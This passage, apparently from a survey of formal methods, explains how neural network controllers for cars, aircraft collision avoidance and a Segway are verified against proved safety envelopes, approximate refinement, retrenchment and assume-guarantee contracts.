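Each hypothesis excludes a particular failure. The envelope's proof is about a model of the physics, so if the real car reacts more slowly than T, checking the network more carefully won't help. The invariant keeps irrelevant states out of the query, but it must still hold after every step. If a developer checked the car's network only between 5 and 10 metres from the wall, the car could leave that stretch after one step, and the check would not cover the next. M can be stricter than the envelope but not looser. If it is stricter, the verifier may reject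 a safe network but will never accept an unsafe one.

Hypothesis 4 is mild. Roughly, a function is Noetherian if its derivatives are polynomials in the function itself and a few similar functions. The sigmoid function σ is Noetherian because its derivative is σ(1 − σ), and nearly all common activation functions are at least piecewise Noetherian. For piecewise polynomial networks, such as ReLU networks, the query is also decidable, meaning that some algorithm always answers it. Hypothesis 5 allows a verifier to return no answer but not to miss a counterexample, and the penalties in the 2026 competition show that not every tool meets this standard. The theorem also assumes that the network's arithmetic is exact, which a later section discusses.

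Networks are trained on a limited range of inputs, so VerSAILLE also lets the developer add a test after each motion that discards all runs outside that range. The theorem still holds, but only for the remaining runs, so the guarantee ends if the car backs away further than the training data went. The query in the previous section avoided this problem by also requiring the car to stay within 10 metres.

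### Why the queries are nonlinear

The car's condition p + Tv⁺ > 0 is linear, so most verifiers can handle it. This changes as soon as the controller chooses an acceleration. In Teuber and colleagues' main example, a car follows another that drives at constant speed. Let d be the gap between them, v the rate at which it changes (negative while it closes) and a the relative acceleration, counted as positive when it widens the gap. If the rear car can brake at B, it needs a distance of v²/(2B) to stop closing in. The invariant is therefore

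d > 0 ∧ 2Bd ≥ v².

With B = 5 m/s² and a closing speed of 20 m/s, the gap must be at least 40 metres. After T seconds at acceleration a, the gap is d + Tv + ½T²a and the rate is v + Ta. To leave enough room for braking, the action has to satisfy

2B(d + Tv + ½T²a) > (v + Ta)².

Multiplying out the right-hand side gives v² + 2Tva + T²a², which contains squares and a product of the network's input v with its output a. The gap could also reach zero partway through the interval and then widen again, so the envelope also requires that the cars are still closing in at the end of the interval, or were already moving apart at its start, or that v² < 2ad, which keeps the smallest gap positive. The condition therefore contains both nonlinear terms and alternatives joined by "or", and standard network verifiers accept neither in this form.

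The Mosaic algorithm turns such a condition into queries that they do accept:

1. It adds linear approximations of each curved condition. For closing speeds up to 100, for example, a gap of 50²/(2B) is certainly enough up to a speed of 50, and 100²/(2B) is enough above that. The exact conditions stay in the formula.
2. It cuts the input space into tiles that don't overlap. Within a tile, it is settled which linear conditions on the inputs hold. All unsafe outputs for that tile go into one query, so the verifier doesn't explore the same inputs repeatedly.
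3. A standard verifier searches each tile for counterexamples. Around any counterexample there is a region in which the same neurons stay on, and there the network is a linear function plus a constant.
4. A solver for polynomial arithmetic checks the exact conditions in that region, with this simple function in place of the network. It discards counterexamples that were only a product of the approximation.

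The solver's problem in the last step has one unknown per network input, however many neurons the network has. Teuber and colleagues prove that Mosaic reports a counterexample exactly when one exists in the range. They also tried six general-purpose solvers directly on two networks of 256 neurons. Each solver ran out of memory, timed out after 12 hours or returned no answer, while their tool, NCubeV, took about one and a half minutes for one network and two minutes for the other.

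Counterexamples from a failed proof can be used to retrain the network. In experiments with the following car, one network produced unsafe actions for about 3 per cent of its inputs, and some of these led to crashes. Teuber and colleagues trained it further, starting about 13 per cent of the runs inside the counterexample regions, and repeated this once. NCubeV then proved the network safe everywhere in the range except at gaps below 0.08, where an emergency brake could take over.

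In another experiment, a network learned to steer a Zeppelin around obstacles in gusty wind. It flew for 30,000 time steps without a crash. Verification found that its actions were potentially unsafe in large parts of the input space, because certain sequences of gusts would have led to a collision. The simulator's random wind almost never produced such sequences.

### Advice for avoiding mid-air collisions

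The largest test so far concerns ACAS X, a system under development at the US Federal Aviation Administration that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. It is meant to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. ACAS X bases its advice on a very large table of scores. Other researchers had trained neural networks to give the same kind of advice, and earlier studies had proved these networks correct in some special cases and incorrect in others.

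The envelope comes from Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*. Suppose the advice is to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more. In the least vigorous permitted response, the pilot accelerates upwards at a quarter of gravity until the aircraft reaches this rate, and then holds it. The aircraft's path is a parabola followed by a straight line, and every other permitted path lies above it. The advice is safe if the other aircraft is always more than 500 feet away horizontally or more than 100 feet below this path. Jeannin and colleagues proved in KeYmaera X that no near collision can occur if all advice meets this condition or its mirror image for descents.

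Teuber and colleagues checked eight networks against this envelope, one for each piece of advice that might already be in force. Each network has 6 hidden layers of 45 neurons. The checks cover an intruder in level flight, up to 8,000 feet above or below the aircraft, with a near collision 6 to 40 seconds away.

| Advice already in force | Result | Hours | Counterexample regions |
|---|---|---|---|
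| Do not climb | safe | 0.35 | none |
| Do not descend | safe | 0.28 | none |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 5.45 | 49,428 |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 5.18 | 34,658 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.05 | 5,360 |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.89 | 11,323 |
| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min | unsafe | 3.66 | 5,259 |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.45 | 7,846 |

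The hours given for the unsafe networks are the time taken to find all counterexample regions. Finding the first took between two and a half minutes and an hour and a half. In one case, the pilot is already climbing on the system's advice when the network switches the advice to a descent, and the aircraft nearly collide six seconds later. Splitting the conditions naively could have produced up to 39 trillion cases for a single network, whereas Mosaic needed about 19,000 queries. Mosaic's last step also had to use exact arithmetic, because with the linear approximations alone, the "do not climb" network would have seemed to have counterexamples.

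The two positive results establish safety only in a limited sense. Teuber and colleagues excluded the output "clear of conflict", which means that the pilot need not act, so the proofs cover the warnings the networks give but not those they fail to give. The envelope also rests on a theorem by Jeannin and colleagues that assumes the pilot responds at once, whereas the ACAS X design allows five seconds for most advice and three for strengthened advice. When intruders climbed or descended, Teuber and colleagues found crashes even with the two networks that had passed.

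The negative results also need careful interpretation. The envelope requires all advice to be safe even if the pilot follows it forever, so some of the counterexamples may be situations that later advice could still correct. Training may not have caused all of them either, since Jeannin and colleagues had also found unsafe advice in the table-based system.

### Proofs with a time limit

The main alternative is to follow the closed loop forward in time, as the competition tools in the previous section do. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) presents a method of this kind, which also stops at a fixed horizon.

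Teuber and colleagues tested four such tools on the car-following problem, with starting states that made up 0.009 per cent of the range NCubeV had covered. One tool took 711 seconds to prove safety for a tenth of a second, and the other three reached no conclusion. NCubeV had taken 124 seconds to cover the whole range for unlimited time. They also tried to use the most successful tool to prove that the car never leaves the invariant. The tool could not represent the invariant's curved boundary, so they had to approximate it. With one choice of settings, the tool reported part of the original network's range as verified despite known counterexamples.

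This comparison favours NCubeV because it receives the invariant as an input. The invariant already specifies when braking comes too late, a hard physical question that the closed-loop tools have to work out from the equations. In the 2026 competition (see the previous section), all four tools managed five seconds of cruise control from a narrow band of starting speeds. Still, if an envelope is known, there is little reason not to use it.

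The two approaches can also be combined. *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates* (2025) uses reachable sets over a short time to find a region in which a controller can keep the system despite disturbances. By induction, the controller can keep it there forever, and a general proof in dL turns the region into a verified envelope.

### Finding the envelope

VerSAILLE needs a proved envelope, which most systems lack. *CESAR* (2023) takes a model with blanks where the controller's conditions should be and fills them in by treating control as a game against the environment. Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Game Control Envelope Synthesis*, extend the idea to a logic of such games. For every decision in the game, their algorithm computes a formula for the states from which the controller can still win, and the envelope permits the choices that lead to those states. They prove that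 a most permissive envelope always exists, but their practical algorithm produces one that may be less permissive so that a program can check it quickly.

Permissiveness matters because a network fails the query whenever its action falls outside the envelope, even if the action is harmless. The game-based method can also require progress, which excludes the car that stays parked, but VerSAILLE's theorem covers only safety.

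Models also change after a proof is finished. Prebet and Platzer (2026), in *Refactoring-as-Propositions*, prove rules for replacing one part of a hybrid program while keeping the safety proof of the whole. Suppose a better sensor lets the car react within 0.3 seconds instead of 0.5. Every motion allowed under the 0.3-second limit is also allowed under the 0.5-second limit, so the new system refines the old one, and the network's guarantee carries over without a new query. Other changes look harmless but can be riskier. For example, inserting "?x = 0; x := 1" with a new variable x has no effect if the program runs once and x starts at 0. Inside a loop, the test fails on the second pass and blocks the program, and a blocked program satisfies any safety condition.

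Another way to avoid a hand-made envelope is to train a second network as a *certificate*. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) describes the procedure. A safety certificate is a function of the state that is, for example, positive on a set of safe states and stays positive after every step. Developers train a network on sampled states to have this property, and a solver then checks it for all states. In 2024, Teuber and colleagues found no comparable work on unlimited time that handled more than 30 neurons. In the 2026 competition, verifiers settled every query about such certificates.

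### Controllers built to be verified

Choosing a controller that is easier to check also helps. Kresse and Lampert (2025), in *Differentiable Weightless Controllers*, replace the weighted sums of an ordinary network with lookup tables, so the trained controller is exactly a Boolean circuit. The controller first compares each input with 63 fixed thresholds and records the results as bits. Each lookup table reads six bits and outputs one, so it is a list of 64 zeros and ones. After two layers of tables, the controller counts the ones in each group of outputs and looks up the action for that count. Training adjusts the tables and their connections with approximate gradients, because a table of bits has no gradient.

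Kresse and Lampert compared these circuits with ordinary networks on five simulated robots. On four of them, including a humanoid, the circuits did about as well. On the fifth, a running robot called HalfCheetah, the circuits' median score was 7,500, compared with 11,500 for the ordinary networks.

The thresholds divide the state space into finitely many boxes, and the controller chooses the same action everywhere in a box. Suppose the car from the earlier sections has such a controller, with a threshold at every metre, and the controller picks −11 between 5 and 6 metres from the wall. With T = 0.5 the car travels 5.5 metres, which is too far if it started at 5.2. Checking the near edge of the box is enough, and replacing −11 with −9 in this box fixes the problem without affecting any other box.

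When the controller chooses an acceleration, the mistake may have happened several steps before the violation, because a car that is going too fast may already be unable to avoid it. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) handles this with a procedure called ReachECO. The procedure follows the closed loop forward until some box could lead to a violation, then looks for other actions that would keep the system safe from there. If there are none, it goes back one step and tries again with a longer horizon. Repairs for different violations may need different actions in the same box, so a constraint solver looks for one controller that satisfies them all and stays close to the original. The changes are then turned into a small additional circuit.

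Kresse and colleagues prove that any controller that ReachECO certifies is safe, and that the procedure always ends. If it tries every action and the constraint solver finishes, it also finds a repair whenever its approximation of the physics can confirm one. If the set of reachable states stops growing, that set is an invariant, so the certificate covers unlimited time.

In the car-following example, this happened for all five trained controllers, from starting states that covered about 96 per cent of the safe states in which the gap was closing. With the exact boundary between safe and hopeless states, verification and repair took about 2 seconds. Repeatedly retraining an ordinary network on the counterexamples from NCubeV took about half an hour on average and changed far more of its behaviour. The comparison involves two different kinds of controller, so the repair procedure may not account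 for the whole difference. When ReachECO was given only the requirement that the cars must not touch, instead of the boundary, it needed about 19 seconds, and full braking had to be specified as the only alternative action.

ReachECO also repaired the controller of a simulated car that had shown no unsafe behaviour in 1,000 test runs. Verification had found a possible violation after three steps, and changing 39 boxes removed it. Some of those boxes may have been harmless, since the procedure overestimates where the car can go. On a spacecraft-docking task from the closed-loop competition, ReachECO certified all three of the researchers' own controllers until docking. In the controller that had misbehaved most, it changed less than 0.001% of the boxes. But Kresse and colleagues had to approximate the motion separately for each task, and they tested only systems with a few variables, far fewer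 than in the humanoid that the same kind of circuit can control.

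## Is a network that stays close to a verified controller good enough?

An envelope permits many actions in each state, so a network can differ from any particular controller and still stay inside it. Many verified controllers, however, compute one exact value from each set of sensor readings. A network trained to copy such a controller will nearly always be slightly off, and even an error in the sixth decimal place violates exact refinement. A group at the University of York therefore weakened the refinement relation to let the network's output differ from that of the controller it replaces by at most a constant ε.

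### A Segway with one learned part

The group's example is a Segway, a two-wheeled robot that must keep moving its wheels under its centre of gravity to stay upright. They model its software in RoboChart, a diagram language with a precise mathematical meaning. In a RoboChart model, the *robotic platform* represents the hardware by the sensor readings it supplies and the commands it accepts. *Controllers* exchange messages with the platform and with each other, and state machines define what each controller does. *Formally Verified Animation for RoboChart using Interaction Trees* (2023) illustrates the language with a chemical-detection robot and a patrol robot.

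Attala (2023), in *Verification of RoboChart Models with Neural Network Components*, describes the Segway's control cycle. A state machine reads the tilt angle x₁ and a gyroscope value x₂, and sends both to a controller called AnglePID, which returns

F(x) = P × x₁ + D × x₂

for two constants P and D. Similar controllers for speed and rotation run only in some cycles. The state machine combines the three results into a speed for each motor. If the robot has tilted too far to recover, it stops the motors instead.

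PID controllers, which are very common in industry, add three terms: one for the current error, one for the accumulated error and one for the error's rate of change. Despite its name, AnglePID has no accumulated term. A controller with that term would have to store the accumulated error between cycles, and the York method only covers controllers that read all their inputs, produce their outputs and retain nothing for the next cycle.

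The network that replaces AnglePID has one hidden neuron and one output neuron, and training set only five numbers. With the weights that Attala lists, rounded to three decimals, it computes

h = ReLU(1.228x₁ + 0.133x₂ + 0.125)

N(x) = ReLU(0.745h − 0.108).

The developers rescale both inputs to lie between 0 and 1. In that range the hidden neuron is always on, so N(x) is 0.915x₁ + 0.099x₂ − 0.014, or 0 where this sum is negative. The network computes almost the same kind of formula as the controller it copies, so the example is an easy test for a network verifier. It is interesting because it shows how a proof about the whole software can include a learned part.

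### Neurons as processes

RoboChart models translate into CSP, a notation for processes that run side by side and interact only by sending values over named channels. *Modelling and Verifying Robotic Software that uses Neural Networks* (Attala, Cavalcanti and Woodcock, 2023) adds networks to these models by turning each neuron into a group of processes. For the Segway's hidden neuron, one process receives x₁ and outputs 1.228x₁, and another does the same for x₂ with its own weight. A third adds the two products and the constant, applies ReLU and sends the result to the next layer. The model hides these internal messages, so only the two inputs and one output are visible to the rest of the software.

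Since the processes run in parallel, they can exchange messages in many different orders. The York group proved that the order never affects the output, so they could continue with a simpler model with a fixed order.

This method is elaborate for a formula with five numbers, but it makes the network and the state machines the same kind of object, and a developer can state requirements for the whole software in terms of sensor readings and motor commands. As a first check, the group restricted the network to a small set of values, compared it with AnglePID using a model checker, and found that each refined the other. *Process-Algebraic Semantics for Verifying Intelligent Robotic Control Software* (Attala, Yan and colleagues, 2025) uses Circus, a combination of CSP and Z, so that the theorem prover Isabelle can reason about real numbers.

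### Refinement up to ε

The York relation loosens the specification. Let Approx(ε, Q) be a process that behaves like the controller Q, except that whenever Q could output a value y, Approx(ε, Q) may output any value between y − ε and y + ε. A network N *conforms* to Q if N refines Approx(ε, Q) in the ordinary sense.

This tolerance applies only to the values on the chosen output channels. The network must still accept every input that the controller would accept, and then offer an output. A network that computed forever without offering an output would fail, even if its weights were accurate.

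Conformance can also be combined with exact refinement. If Q refines P and N conforms to Q, then N conforms to P with the same ε. The group needed this result because AnglePID was originally an operation inside the Segway's main state machine. They used exact refinement to move it into its own controller, and then replaced it with the network.

If one network stays within ε of AnglePID and a second stays within ε of the first, the second may differ from AnglePID by as much as 2ε. Attala notes that conformance is therefore not transitive, so it can't be used to compare one network with another. He adds that it is not compositional in general, which means that replacing one component with an approximate one does not always keep the whole system within ε. Suppose another component brakes whenever it receives a value above 0.5. If the controller sends 0.49 and the network sends 0.51, a difference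 of 0.02 determines whether the robot brakes. The Segway avoids this problem because its state machine only adds the network's output to other numbers, so the error reaches the motor commands at its original size, and it uses the measured tilt to determine whether to stop the motors.

### Dividing the proof between Isabelle and Marabou

The 2025 paper reduces conformance to a statement about numbers. With general theorems about Circus processes, which the group formalised in Isabelle, it is enough to show that

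|N(x) − F(x)| ≤ ε

for every input x in the range. Because the controller has no memory, one cycle is representative of all of them.

Marabou, a neural network verifier, handles the inequality. The queries that the group gives it compare the network's output with fixed numbers, whereas F(x) changes with x. Attala and colleagues therefore cut the range of each input into 100 intervals, which divides the square of possible inputs into small boxes. F never decreases when an input increases, so within a box it is smallest at the corner where both inputs are lowest and largest at the opposite corner. Call these two values F(lo) and F(hi). Marabou searches each box for an input with

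N(x) ≥ F(lo) + ε + δ or N(x) ≤ F(hi) − ε − δ.

If Marabou finds no counterexample, the network's output is less than ε + δ above F(x), because F(x) is at least F(lo), and less than ε + δ below it, because F(x) is at most F(hi). The check needs δ, here one millionth, because Marabou cannot express strict inequalities. The 2023 paper had the two corners the other way round, so a network that passes its check may be off by ε plus the amount F rises across the box.

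For the Segway, the group reports ε = 0.085 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the network may be wrong by up to about a twelfth of the full range. A smaller ε requires smaller boxes, because no network can pass the check if F rises by more than 2ε within a box. With 100 intervals per input, two inputs give 10,000 boxes, while five inputs, as in the aircraft networks that verifiers now handle routinely, would give ten billion.

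The boxes weren't really necessary for this network. With the weights in Attala's thesis, N − F is linear on each side of the line where the output neuron switches off. Its extremes must lie at the four corners of the square or at the two points where that line meets the edges, so six calculations would find the largest error. The boxes become useful when the controller's formula is curved.

For the original software, the group proved in Isabelle that if P is the only nonzero constant, both motors receive a speed of P times the tilt angle, for every angle up to the maximum. With the network in place, the same result holds to within the tolerance ε.

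Part of the work was still manual in 2025. The tools generate the Circus model from the diagrams automatically, but the automatic translation of that model into the form Isabelle uses for refinement proofs was unfinished. Marabou can issue a certificate for each negative answer, but Isabelle did not yet check these certificates, though this was planned.

### From close outputs to safe motion

The property about motor speeds does not establish whether the Segway stays upright. Conformance compares the network and the controller on the same sensor readings, but on a real robot the first slightly different command changes the tilt slightly, and from then on the two would receive different readings. Attala and colleagues note this limit when they compare their relation with earlier work on approximate refinement in Event-B, since theirs deals with a network's outputs and not with the trajectories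 of a physical system. In *Verifying System-Level Properties of Neural-Network Robotic Controllers*, Attala, Cavalcanti and Woodcock (2024) also list possible instability among the reasons not to use a network for control.

A simplified robot with a single state variable x, its tilt, shows what can happen. Suppose that without any motor command the tilt grows by a tenth in every step, and that a command u adds 0.1u:

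x′ = 1.1x + 0.1u.

A verified controller picks u = −2x, which gives x′ = 0.9x, so the robot gradually straightens up. A network picks −2x plus an error of at most ε. Let e be the difference between the tilt under the network and the tilt under the controller, starting from 0. Then e′ = 0.9e + 0.1 × error. More generally, if the closed loop multiplies a deviation by a in each step and passes on b times the output error, then after k steps

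|e| ≤ |b|ε(1 + |a| + |a|² + … + |a|ᵏ⁻¹).

When |a| is below 1, the sum in brackets never exceeds 1/(1 − |a|), so the deviation stays below

|b|ε / (1 − |a|).

With a = 0.9, b = 0.1 and ε = 0.05 this is 0.05, however long the robot runs. With a = 1.1, no bound exists. A constant error of 0.05 then produces a deviation of 5.8 after 50 steps and about 689 after 100. Two networks with the same ε can therefore be harmless in one loop and disastrous in another, and nothing in the York proof determines a or b, because the model doesn't describe how the Segway moves. (The bound also assumes that the readings stay within the range where someone has proved ε.)

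Even a bounded deviation can cause a crash. The car from the earlier sections sets v = −p every half-second, which halves its distance from the wall each time and never brings it to zero. A network that always outputs −p + 0.1 is also safe, as an earlier section showed. A network that always outputs −p − 0.1 has the same ε, and the loop is very stable, with a = 0.5 and b = 0.5, so the deviation always stays below 0.1 metres. But each step takes the car from p to p/2 − 0.05. Starting at 10 metres, it moves to 4.95, then 2.425, and hits the wall at the seventh step.

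The original controller was safe, but it left no margin for the network's error. Suppose the verified controller instead picks v = 0.2 − p, so that the car approaches a point 0.2 metres from the wall but never reaches it. A network within 0.1 of this controller changes the car's position by less than 0.1 metres, so the car stays at least 0.1 metres from the wall.

Another way to use the margin avoids comparing trajectories altogether. The developer proves that the original controller satisfies a stricter version of the envelope's guard,

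p + Tv > Tε.

An error of at most ε in v moves the car by at most Tε, so the network's choice still satisfies p + Tv > 0. The network then refines the envelope exactly, and the old safety proof applies without any condition on a. The controller that picks 0.2 − p passes this test everywhere, but the one that picks −p fails it within 10 centimetres of the wall, which is where the car crashed.

*Specification-aware Robustness Margins for Symbolic Controllers* (Ait Si, Girard and Saoud, 2026) also shows how to compute margins of this kind, for controllers that divide the state space into finitely many cells and assign actions to each cell. For a cell, an action and a target set, the margin is the farthest a disturbance could shift the next state without pushing it out of the set. For safety, the target is a set of states in which the controller can keep the system. A network that imitates such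 a controller stays safe if its output error shifts the next state by less than the margin. The margin may differ between cells, so the network can make larger errors in the middle of the safe region than near its edge. The paper proves that its margins are larger than those from an earlier method, which had to preserve a general relation between the abstract and the concrete system instead of one particular requirement.

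Other researchers include the physical system in the proof from the start. *Compositional Neural Cyber Physical System Verification* (2026) connects a language for specifying networks to several theorem provers, including Isabelle and Rocq. It uses Rocq to prove that a medical device with a neural controller stays safe for unlimited time.

### Approximate simulation

Control theorists generalize the trajectory argument with *approximate simulation relations*. These work like the simulation relation in the first section, except that the outputs of linked states may differ by up to ε. Every step must still lead to another linked pair.

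For the tilting robot with a = 0.9, suppose the relation links any two tilts that differ by at most 0.05. After one step they differ by at most 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.05, so the relation still links them. With a = 1.1, a difference of r can grow to 1.1r + 0.005, so no fixed tolerance works. In this relation, ε limits how far the robot's state can deviate at every step, whereas in the York relation it limits the error of a single output.

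Exact refinement preserves every safety property of the abstract system, but approximate simulation with tolerance ε preserves only those that the abstract system satisfies by a margin of more than ε. The tolerances also accumulate along a chain of refinements. *Complete Abstractions of Monotone Control Systems* (Saoud, Makdesi and colleagues, 2026) proves, for its own version of the relation, that a step with tolerance ε₁ followed by one with tolerance ε₂ gives a total tolerance of ε₁ + ε₂. Ten steps with a tolerance of 0.01 each would use up a margin of 0.1.

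Some methods make the relation work in both directions, so that each system can match the other. Saoud and colleagues point out that these methods also need a form of *incremental stability*, which roughly means that trajectories from different starting points draw closer together. For the one-variable robot, this condition is |a| < 1.

Their new relation no longer requires the two systems to stay close. It applies to *monotone* systems, in which a larger state, input or disturbance never leads to a smaller next state. Traffic is typical, because more cars on a road now mean at least as many later. The concrete output may exceed the abstract one by at most ε but may fall below it by any amount. This is enough for requirements like "the queue never exceeds 30 cars", because a shorter queue can't violate them. The same idea distinguishes the two networks that drive the car, but with the direction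 reversed. Both differ from the controller by 0.1, but the one that picks −p + 0.1 errs away from the wall.

The same paper also considers what a failed search for a controller means. Usually, if no controller works for an abstract system, one may still exist for the real system, because the abstraction allows behaviour that the real system never shows. Saoud and colleagues build a second abstraction such that if no controller works for it, none works for the real system either. The designer can make the two abstractions as close as desired by using a finer grid.

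### Retrenchment

A constant ε poorly describes a component that is accurate most of the time and occasionally far off. Retrenchment, which Richard Banach and Michael Poppleton introduced in 1998, allows for such exceptions. In *Retrenchment*, they call the usual proof obligations of refinement "unforgiving". Banach, Poppleton and colleagues write in *Engineering and theoretical underpinnings of retrenchment* (2007) that a step can fail to be a refinement on a "legal technicality" and still be sound engineering.

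In refinement, the linking invariant J must hold again after every step. Retrenchment replaces this conclusion with

J(a′, w′) ∨ K,

where K is a *concession*, a formula that describes what may happen when the two models part ways. Further conditions can restrict the situations in which the developer has to prove anything at all. Fraser and Banach, in *Mechanized Support for Retrenchment*, use addition as an example. The abstract machine adds natural numbers of any size, while a computer can only store numbers up to some limit. Exact refinement fails because of sums that almost nobody will ever compute. A concession could specify that the machine reports an error in those cases and leaves its stored values unchanged.

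The concession could list the inputs on which the network departs from the controller and limit how far it departs. This would document the exceptions precisely, but the safety proof would no longer carry over automatically. The induction in refinement proves J after each step and assumes it for the next. After a step that satisfies only K, J may be false, so the developer needs a separate argument that the system is still safe and will return to states where J holds.

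*Graded Refinement, Retrenchment, and Simulation* (2023) develops the theory for systems that alternate between following an ideal model closely and departing far from it. Its case study is a control system that protects buildings during earthquakes. A trained policy may behave similarly if it copies its teacher well in familiar states and badly in rare ones. But writing the concession requires knowing in which states the policy copies badly, and finding them for a large network is itself a verification problem.

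## Can contracts replace knowledge of how the network works?

Proving that a network refines an envelope or stays close to a verified controller requires examining its weights. A contract states only what a component may rely on and what it must deliver. The safety proof for the rest of the system uses only these two conditions, so it works whether a short hand-written program or a network with a million weights meets them.

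### Assumptions and guarantees

Benveniste, Caillaud and Passerone (2007) proposed a general model of contracts for embedded systems, and the standard account of the theory is now *Contracts for System Design* (Benveniste, Damm and colleagues, 2018). In *Some Algebraic Aspects of Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Incer, Benveniste and Sangiovanni-Vincentelli, 2023), a contract is a pair C = (A, G) of sets of behaviours, where A is the assumption and G the guarantee. A component M is a set of behaviours too, and two components that run together show only the behaviours that both allow. M satisfies the contract if, in every environment whose behaviours all lie in A, the resulting behaviours all lie in G. The most permissive such environment is A itself, so the condition comes down to

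M ∩ A ⊆ G.

Equivalently, M ⊆ G ∪ ¬A, where ¬A is the set of behaviours outside A. If the assumption fails, the component satisfies the contract whatever it does.

A contract C′ = (A′, G′) refines C if it assumes no more and guarantees no less:

A ⊆ A′ and G′ ∪ ¬A′ ⊆ G ∪ ¬A.

The two inclusions run in opposite directions. As in the first section, refinement may remove behaviours from the component but not from the environment, because the new component has to work everywhere the old one did. For example, a distance sensor's contract might guarantee an error of at most 2 metres when visibility is at least 100 metres. A contract that guarantees an error of at most 1 metre when visibility is at least 50 metres refines the first. A contract with the same 1-metre maximum error that requires 200 metres of visibility does not, because it guarantees nothing when visibility is 150 metres.

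### A sensor and a brake

Suppose the car from the earlier sections has this sensor. Let w be the visibility, p the true distance to the wall and m the measured distance, all in metres. The car needs two contracts, whose conditions must hold at all times:

| Component | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | w ≥ 100 | \|m − p\| ≤ 2 |
| Braking controller | \|m − p\| ≤ 3 | p > 0 |

One controller that satisfies its contract subtracts 3 from the reading m and drives half of the resulting distance in each half-second. It sets v = −(m − 3), or 0 if m is at most 3. Since m − 3 is never more than p, the car covers at most p/2 per step and never reaches the wall.

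If G₁ and G₂ already include the behaviours outside A₁ and A₂, the contract for two components together is

C₁ ∥ C₂ = ((A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂), G₁ ∩ G₂).

The part ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂) contains only behaviours that two correct components can never show together, so allowing these behaviours does no harm. *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026) describes the composition as the strongest contract that a system satisfies whenever its components satisfy their own contracts.

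For the car, the formula gives a contract that still mentions the measurement error, which nobody outside the car can see. Incer, Badithela and colleagues (2023), in *Pacti*, prove a rule for removing such internal quantities. The rule keeps the sensor's assumption and replaces the controller's assumption with any condition on outside quantities that implies it, given the sensor's assumption and guarantee. Here the sensor guarantees an error of at most 2, which implies the controller's assumption of at most 3, so no further condition is necessary. The system's contract assumes w ≥ 100 and guarantees p > 0. The assumption about the error is gone, but the one about visibility remains, and neither component can ensure visibility in fog.

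Now the developers retrain the sensor's network, and its maximum error rises to 4 metres. No condition on visibility can reduce this bound to 3 metres, so the only contract left for the system has an assumption that can never hold. If the readings are always 4 metres too high, the car goes from 10 metres away from the wall to 4.5, 1.75 and 0.375, and hits it at the fourth step. This crash violates neither component's contract, because the sensor's new guarantee allows errors of up to 4 metres and the controller's contract requires nothing when the error is above 3.

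A car may be safe even when the composition fails, because an assumption may be stricter than necessary. *Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification* (2013) deals with the *weakest assumption*, which admits every environment in which the component is safe. For this controller it is m < 2p + 3, since the car stops short of the wall exactly when (m − 3)/2 < p. Readings that are 4 metres too high violate this only within the last metre. A retrained sensor that is off by 4 metres far from the wall but by less than 3 close to it would therefore be safe.

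The developers can also change the controller. An operation called the *quotient* takes the contracts of the system and one component and returns the contract for the missing component. With the retrained sensor, the quotient requires a controller that avoids the wall whenever visibility is at least 100 metres and the sensor's error is at most 4 metres. A controller that subtracts 4 metres from the reading instead of 3 meets this contract. But if the readings are 4 metres too low, the car never gets closer than 8 metres to the wall.

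Composition is monotonic, meaning that refining one contract refines the composition, so separate teams can develop the parts. In an example by Incer and colleagues, a company builds one component itself and gives a supplier the contract for the other. Any component that satisfies the contract will fit, and the supplier doesn't have to reveal how it works.

However, the contract's terms must mean the same thing on both sides. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) warns that contracts are insufficient if the interface between components does not preserve the meaning they depend on. Suppose the sensor measures from 2 metres behind the front bumper, while the controller needs the distance from the bumper. A reading within 2 metres of the true distance from the sensor can then be up to 4 metres too high for the controller.

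### When each component relies on the other

Suppose the sensor's picture blurs at high speed, so its contract also assumes that the car drives at no more than 20 metres per second. The controller guarantees this limit, but only if the error is at most 3 metres. Each component now assumes what the other guarantees, so concluding that both guarantees hold looks circular.

Abadi and Lamport (1995), in *Conjoining Specifications*, use a small example to show that when two processes each guarantee a property only if the other's property holds, it is sometimes right and sometimes wrong to conclude that both properties hold. Two variables, c and d, start at 0. One process keeps copying d into c, and the other keeps copying c into d. The first process guarantees that c is always 0 if d is always 0, and the second guarantees the reverse. Together they do keep both variables at 0. The first process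 also guarantees that c eventually becomes 1 if d does, and the second again guarantees the reverse, but neither variable ever becomes 1.

Safety properties differ because a violation happens at a particular step. Abadi and Lamport require that if the environment has behaved correctly up to step n, the component must behave correctly up to step n + 1. This makes the circular argument valid by induction. Both guarantees hold at the start, and if both hold up to step n, each component's assumption has held up to step n, so both guarantees hold up to step n + 1. The induction doesn't work for "eventually 1" because there is no step at which it first fails. At every step, it could still come true later. Abadi and Lamport call such violations "sins of omission".

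The sensor and controller pass this test if the blur in one reading depends on the speed chosen a step earlier. If each depended on the other at the same instant, both could fail at once. The composition formula above does not represent steps, so when two contracts are circular, the combined contract still assumes that their guarantees do not both fail.

The guarantees must also concern different components. In *A Logical View of Composition*, Abadi and Plotkin consider two processes, each of which controls one number and guarantees never to decrease it as long as the other number never decreases. The circular rule is sound here because any step that decreases a number can be traced to one particular process. If both guarantees were the same statement M, each contract would read "M, if M". Every component satisfies that contract, so the rule would prove M without any information about the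 components.

Circular assumptions also arise when a developer refines two parts separately. Abadi and Lamport describe a program that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers, a and b. One process subtracts b from a whenever a is larger, and the other subtracts a from b whenever b is larger. A more detailed version of the first process copies b before it compares and subtracts. This version is not a refinement on its own, because b might change after the copy. It is a refinement if we assume that b stays fixed while a is larger, which the other process ensures.

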